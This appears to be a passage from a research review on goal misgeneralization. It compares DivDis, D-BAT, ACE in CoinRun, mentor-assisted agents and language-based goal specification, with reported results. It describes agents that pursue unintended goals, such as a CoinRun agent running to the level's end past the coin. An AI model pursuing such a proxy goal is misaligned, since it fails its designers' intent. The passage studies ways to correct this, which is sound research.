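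Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds over land or water. They removed every training image that showed a waterbird over land or a landbird over water, so the background perfectly predicted the label. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, compared with 36.0% for two independently trained networks followed by the same selection step. The labels were little help in choosing between the independent networks, presumably because both had learned the background. In tests where a shortcut perfectly predicted the training labels, DivDis with four deployment labels also beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

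DivDis also did well on the stacked images of digits and vehicles, where models had shown an extreme simplicity bias. When the digit always matched the vehicle in training, existing methods did no better than guessing, while DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy. One label was enough to pick the right head. A person could also choose without a label by looking at a heat map of the part of the image each head had used.

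DivDis had weaker results on photographs of celebrities. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, whether or not the researchers tuned its settings with labels identifying the groups. A rival method reached 81.1% with those labels and 40.6% without them, so DivDis did better only when the labels weren't available.

### Comparing DivDis and D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method called D-BAT at about the same time. It trains separate networks one after another. The first trains normally. The second must fit the same labels but pays a penalty on each unlabelled input for agreeing with the first. If the two networks give class A probabilities of $p_1$ and $p_2$, the penalty is

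$$-\ln\big[\,p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is the probability that the two networks would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its predicted probabilities. If the first network gives class A a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 1.7 when the second network also gives it 0.9, and about 0.2 when the second gives it 0.1.

The two penalties can favour different pairs of predictors. Suppose the unlabelled data consist only of red squares and blue circles. A colour rule and a shape rule then disagree every time, so you can predict each one's answers perfectly from the other's. Their mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum, so DivDis would avoid the pair it should find, while D-BAT would favour it. Pagliardini and colleagues confirmed this with points on a plane and concluded that mutual information is the wrong measure. That seems too strong,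 because mutual information works when the unlabelled data also include ordinary cases, as they did in a similar experiment by Lee and colleagues.

The table shows D-BAT's accuracy after a shift, for whichever of two networks did better on validation data. In the last column, the unlabelled inputs came from a different source than the test data, such as another hospital.

| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled test inputs | D-BAT, other unlabelled inputs |
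|---|---|---|---|
| Digits whose colour always matched their shape | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit stacked on a garment | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit stacked on a vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |
| Tumours at a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

The 90.1% comes from an easier version with only five digits, on which ordinary training scored 27.1%. The largest gains are on artificial data, where the shortcut predicted the label perfectly. On a set of pictures of household and office objects in different styles, D-BAT made no clear difference to a single network. On Camelyon17, DivDis scored 90.4% using unlabelled images from a hospital other than the test hospital, so the fair comparison is with D-BAT's 88.8%. Both figures vary by one or two points between runs, so neither method is clearly better.

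### When the intended predictor is missing

Pagliardini and colleagues assume that some predictor is optimal on both the training data and the new data. This assumption excludes structural conflicts. In those conflicts, neither method is likely to produce the intended rule, because every candidate must first fit the training labels.

The candidates may also not include a suitable predictor, even if one exists. If circles are always smooth and squares always rough in the unlabelled data too, a shape head and a texture head give identical answers, so no penalty on agreement can separate them. The method might then return one head that uses colour and one that uses texture, and labelling a red square would lead the team to choose the texture head even if it wanted shape. The unlabelled data, like training data, therefore need to cover cases where these features differ, although most of the data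 can stay unlabelled.

If every head is wrong, step 4 still returns the least bad one. A team should therefore check the winner's accuracy on the new labels as well as its rank.

Networks can also disagree without using different cues. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that the second network may learn to recognise which inputs come from the unlabelled set and give the opposite answer on those. This happens when telling the two sets apart is easier than learning another cue, and large networks are more prone to it. The best weight for the penalty ranged from 1 down to one millionth, depending on the network and the data. Too much weight is harmful when the first network is right about the unlabelled inputs, because the second can then disagree only by being wrong.

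### Two candidate rewards in CoinRun

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to an agent. The agent trains on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then explores 50 levels with the coin in random places, where it gets no rewards. An algorithm called ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation") compares images from these new levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training. It then produces two reward functions that could explain the training rewards. One turned out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

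The researchers trained a "prudent" agent on the average of the two candidate rewards. For a second agent, a person saw one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the right one, which gave one bit of information. That agent then trained for 100,000 steps in the new kind of level, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. The researchers compared both agents with a standard agent and with a baseline that moved right at random, with or without jumping.

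| Agent | New levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent, no human choice | 65.42% |
| Agent after one human choice | 71.70% |

The baseline matters because an agent running right will often hit the coin by accident. The standard agent beat the baseline by only 3.63 points, perhaps just because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent with the human choice beat the baseline by 16.20 points. In one level it turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the far wall.

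With 50,000 test levels per agent, luck in the choice of levels can't explain these gaps. But the ACE agents practised in levels of the new kind and the standard agent did not, so some of the gain could come from practice. A useful control would have been a standard agent trained for just as long in the new levels but rewarded for reaching the end. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. ACE is also proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues tested it in only one environment, so outsiders cannot easily check how far the result extends.

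This method needs levels like those in deployment, and it needs either a person to choose between the two candidate goals or an agent that pursues both. If neither candidate had been the coin, the person could only have picked the better of two wrong goals, and the agent would have trained on that one.

### Asking for help

An agent could also leave the choice open and ask an expert when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried this in CoinRun. The expert was a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places. It chose the first agent's next action whenever the first agent asked for help.

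The researchers first had the agent ask for help when it was unsure what to do. They measured its uncertainty in five ways, all based on the probabilities it gave to its possible actions. All five did better than no help, even when the agent asked rarely. But the agent usually asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and seldom when it met the coin in the middle of a level. This makes sense for an agent that has learned to run right, because a coin in an odd place doesn't make it less certain about which action to take.

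They then used an anomaly detector, a program that flags inputs unlike those seen in training. This worked better, especially when it examined the agent's internal activity instead of the raw image. But asking at random moments worked about as well as the detector and clearly better than the five measures of uncertainty. Random requests probably helped because many came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

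To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone. The policy that received the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The policy that received only the agent's internal activity asked more often when the coin wasn't visible (13.4% of steps) than when it was (6.1%), and tended to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

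The researchers suggest that the agent's internal activity did not represent the coin, the intended goal, at all. The agent could earn every reward in training without representing it. If they are right, no rule based on that activity, however sensitive, could detect that a coin is out of place. An expert could then help only if something else triggered the request.

Disagreement between candidate predictors might be a better trigger for asking for help. Pagliardini and colleagues found some support for this with image classifiers. On pictures from unfamiliar classes, ordinary ensembles often gave their answer a probability above 0.9, while ensembles trained to disagree mostly stayed below 0.7. The ensembles trained to disagree were almost as accurate on familiar classes (91.2%, compared with 92%). An agent with one policy that seeks the coin and another that seeks the end of the level could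 ask for help whenever the two chose different actions. It still wouldn't ask when both were wrong in the same way.

Later work suggests that agents generally struggle to decide when to ask for help. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid worlds, video games and simulated robot tasks. The agent could hand control to an expert and take it back, but each step of help reduced its reward, and it could not practise with the expert beforehand. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best possible policy.

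Without the expert, it is hard even to choose between methods. Danesh and colleagues simulate the situation on the training tasks, using a deliberately undertrained copy of the agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. Choosing policies this way worked well in their tests, and they attribute the remaining gap to the policies being too simple. But the simulation may be less informative about goal misgeneralization, since an undertrained agent mostly needs help because it lacks skill, while the CoinRun agent was skilled and had the wrong goal.

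All these methods need a helper who knows the intended goal in the new situation. If the helper shares the agent's mistake, asking for help more often won't correct it.

### Describing the goal in words

Instructions can separate goals that earn the same rewards. In CoinRun, for example, "get the coin" and "go to the end" are different sentences. In the master's thesis *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, Starace (2023) treats both rewards and sentences as ways of communicating a task. Both lose some of what the designer had in mind, but Starace expects rewards to lose more for the same effort. If a description fits $k$ equally likely goals, it leaves $\log_2 k$ bits undecided. With two goals, the coin and the end of the level, that is one bit, which the person supplied to the ACE agent.

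A sentence helps only if the agent connects it to the right behaviour. If every training level came with the same instruction, "get the coin", an agent could ignore it and still earn every reward. For the instruction to affect behaviour, training has to include other instructions, or the agent has to start from a model that has already learned what coins are. Even then, the agent can still act out of habit, as the language models did when they worked out the right answer to a maths question and then chose option A.

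The link between words and behaviour can be underspecified too. *STEVE-1* (2023) describes a Minecraft agent that follows prompts. Shown a video of someone punching a cow, the agent sometimes runs to the nearest animal of any kind and punches that, which is useful when there are no cows nearby. When asked to look up and punch a tree, an earlier version trained on less data often punched the air, while one trained on more data walked to a tree first. More data reduced the errors in this example, but the researchers had not yet measured how errors change with scale.

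Recent proposals give language a larger role. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses feedback from a large language model during training so that the model's knowledge of the task might fill in what the reward leaves unspecified. However, the agent can also pick up the language model's errors. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes learning explicit constraints in words, because preferences left implicit in human ratings often fail to keep a model within its limits outside the training distribution.

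Written rules can also be ambiguous. In the conference talk *Building Better Rules and Finding Shallow Alignment in AI Agents*, Henderson (2025) discussed ways to check rules for ambiguities, much as programmers use software to flag suspicious code. Such checks may catch a sentence with two readings, but a clear sentence can still leave out something its writer never considered. For example, "Book a restaurant for me and my friends" is clear enough, but it doesn't cover what Alice's assistant should do during a pandemic.
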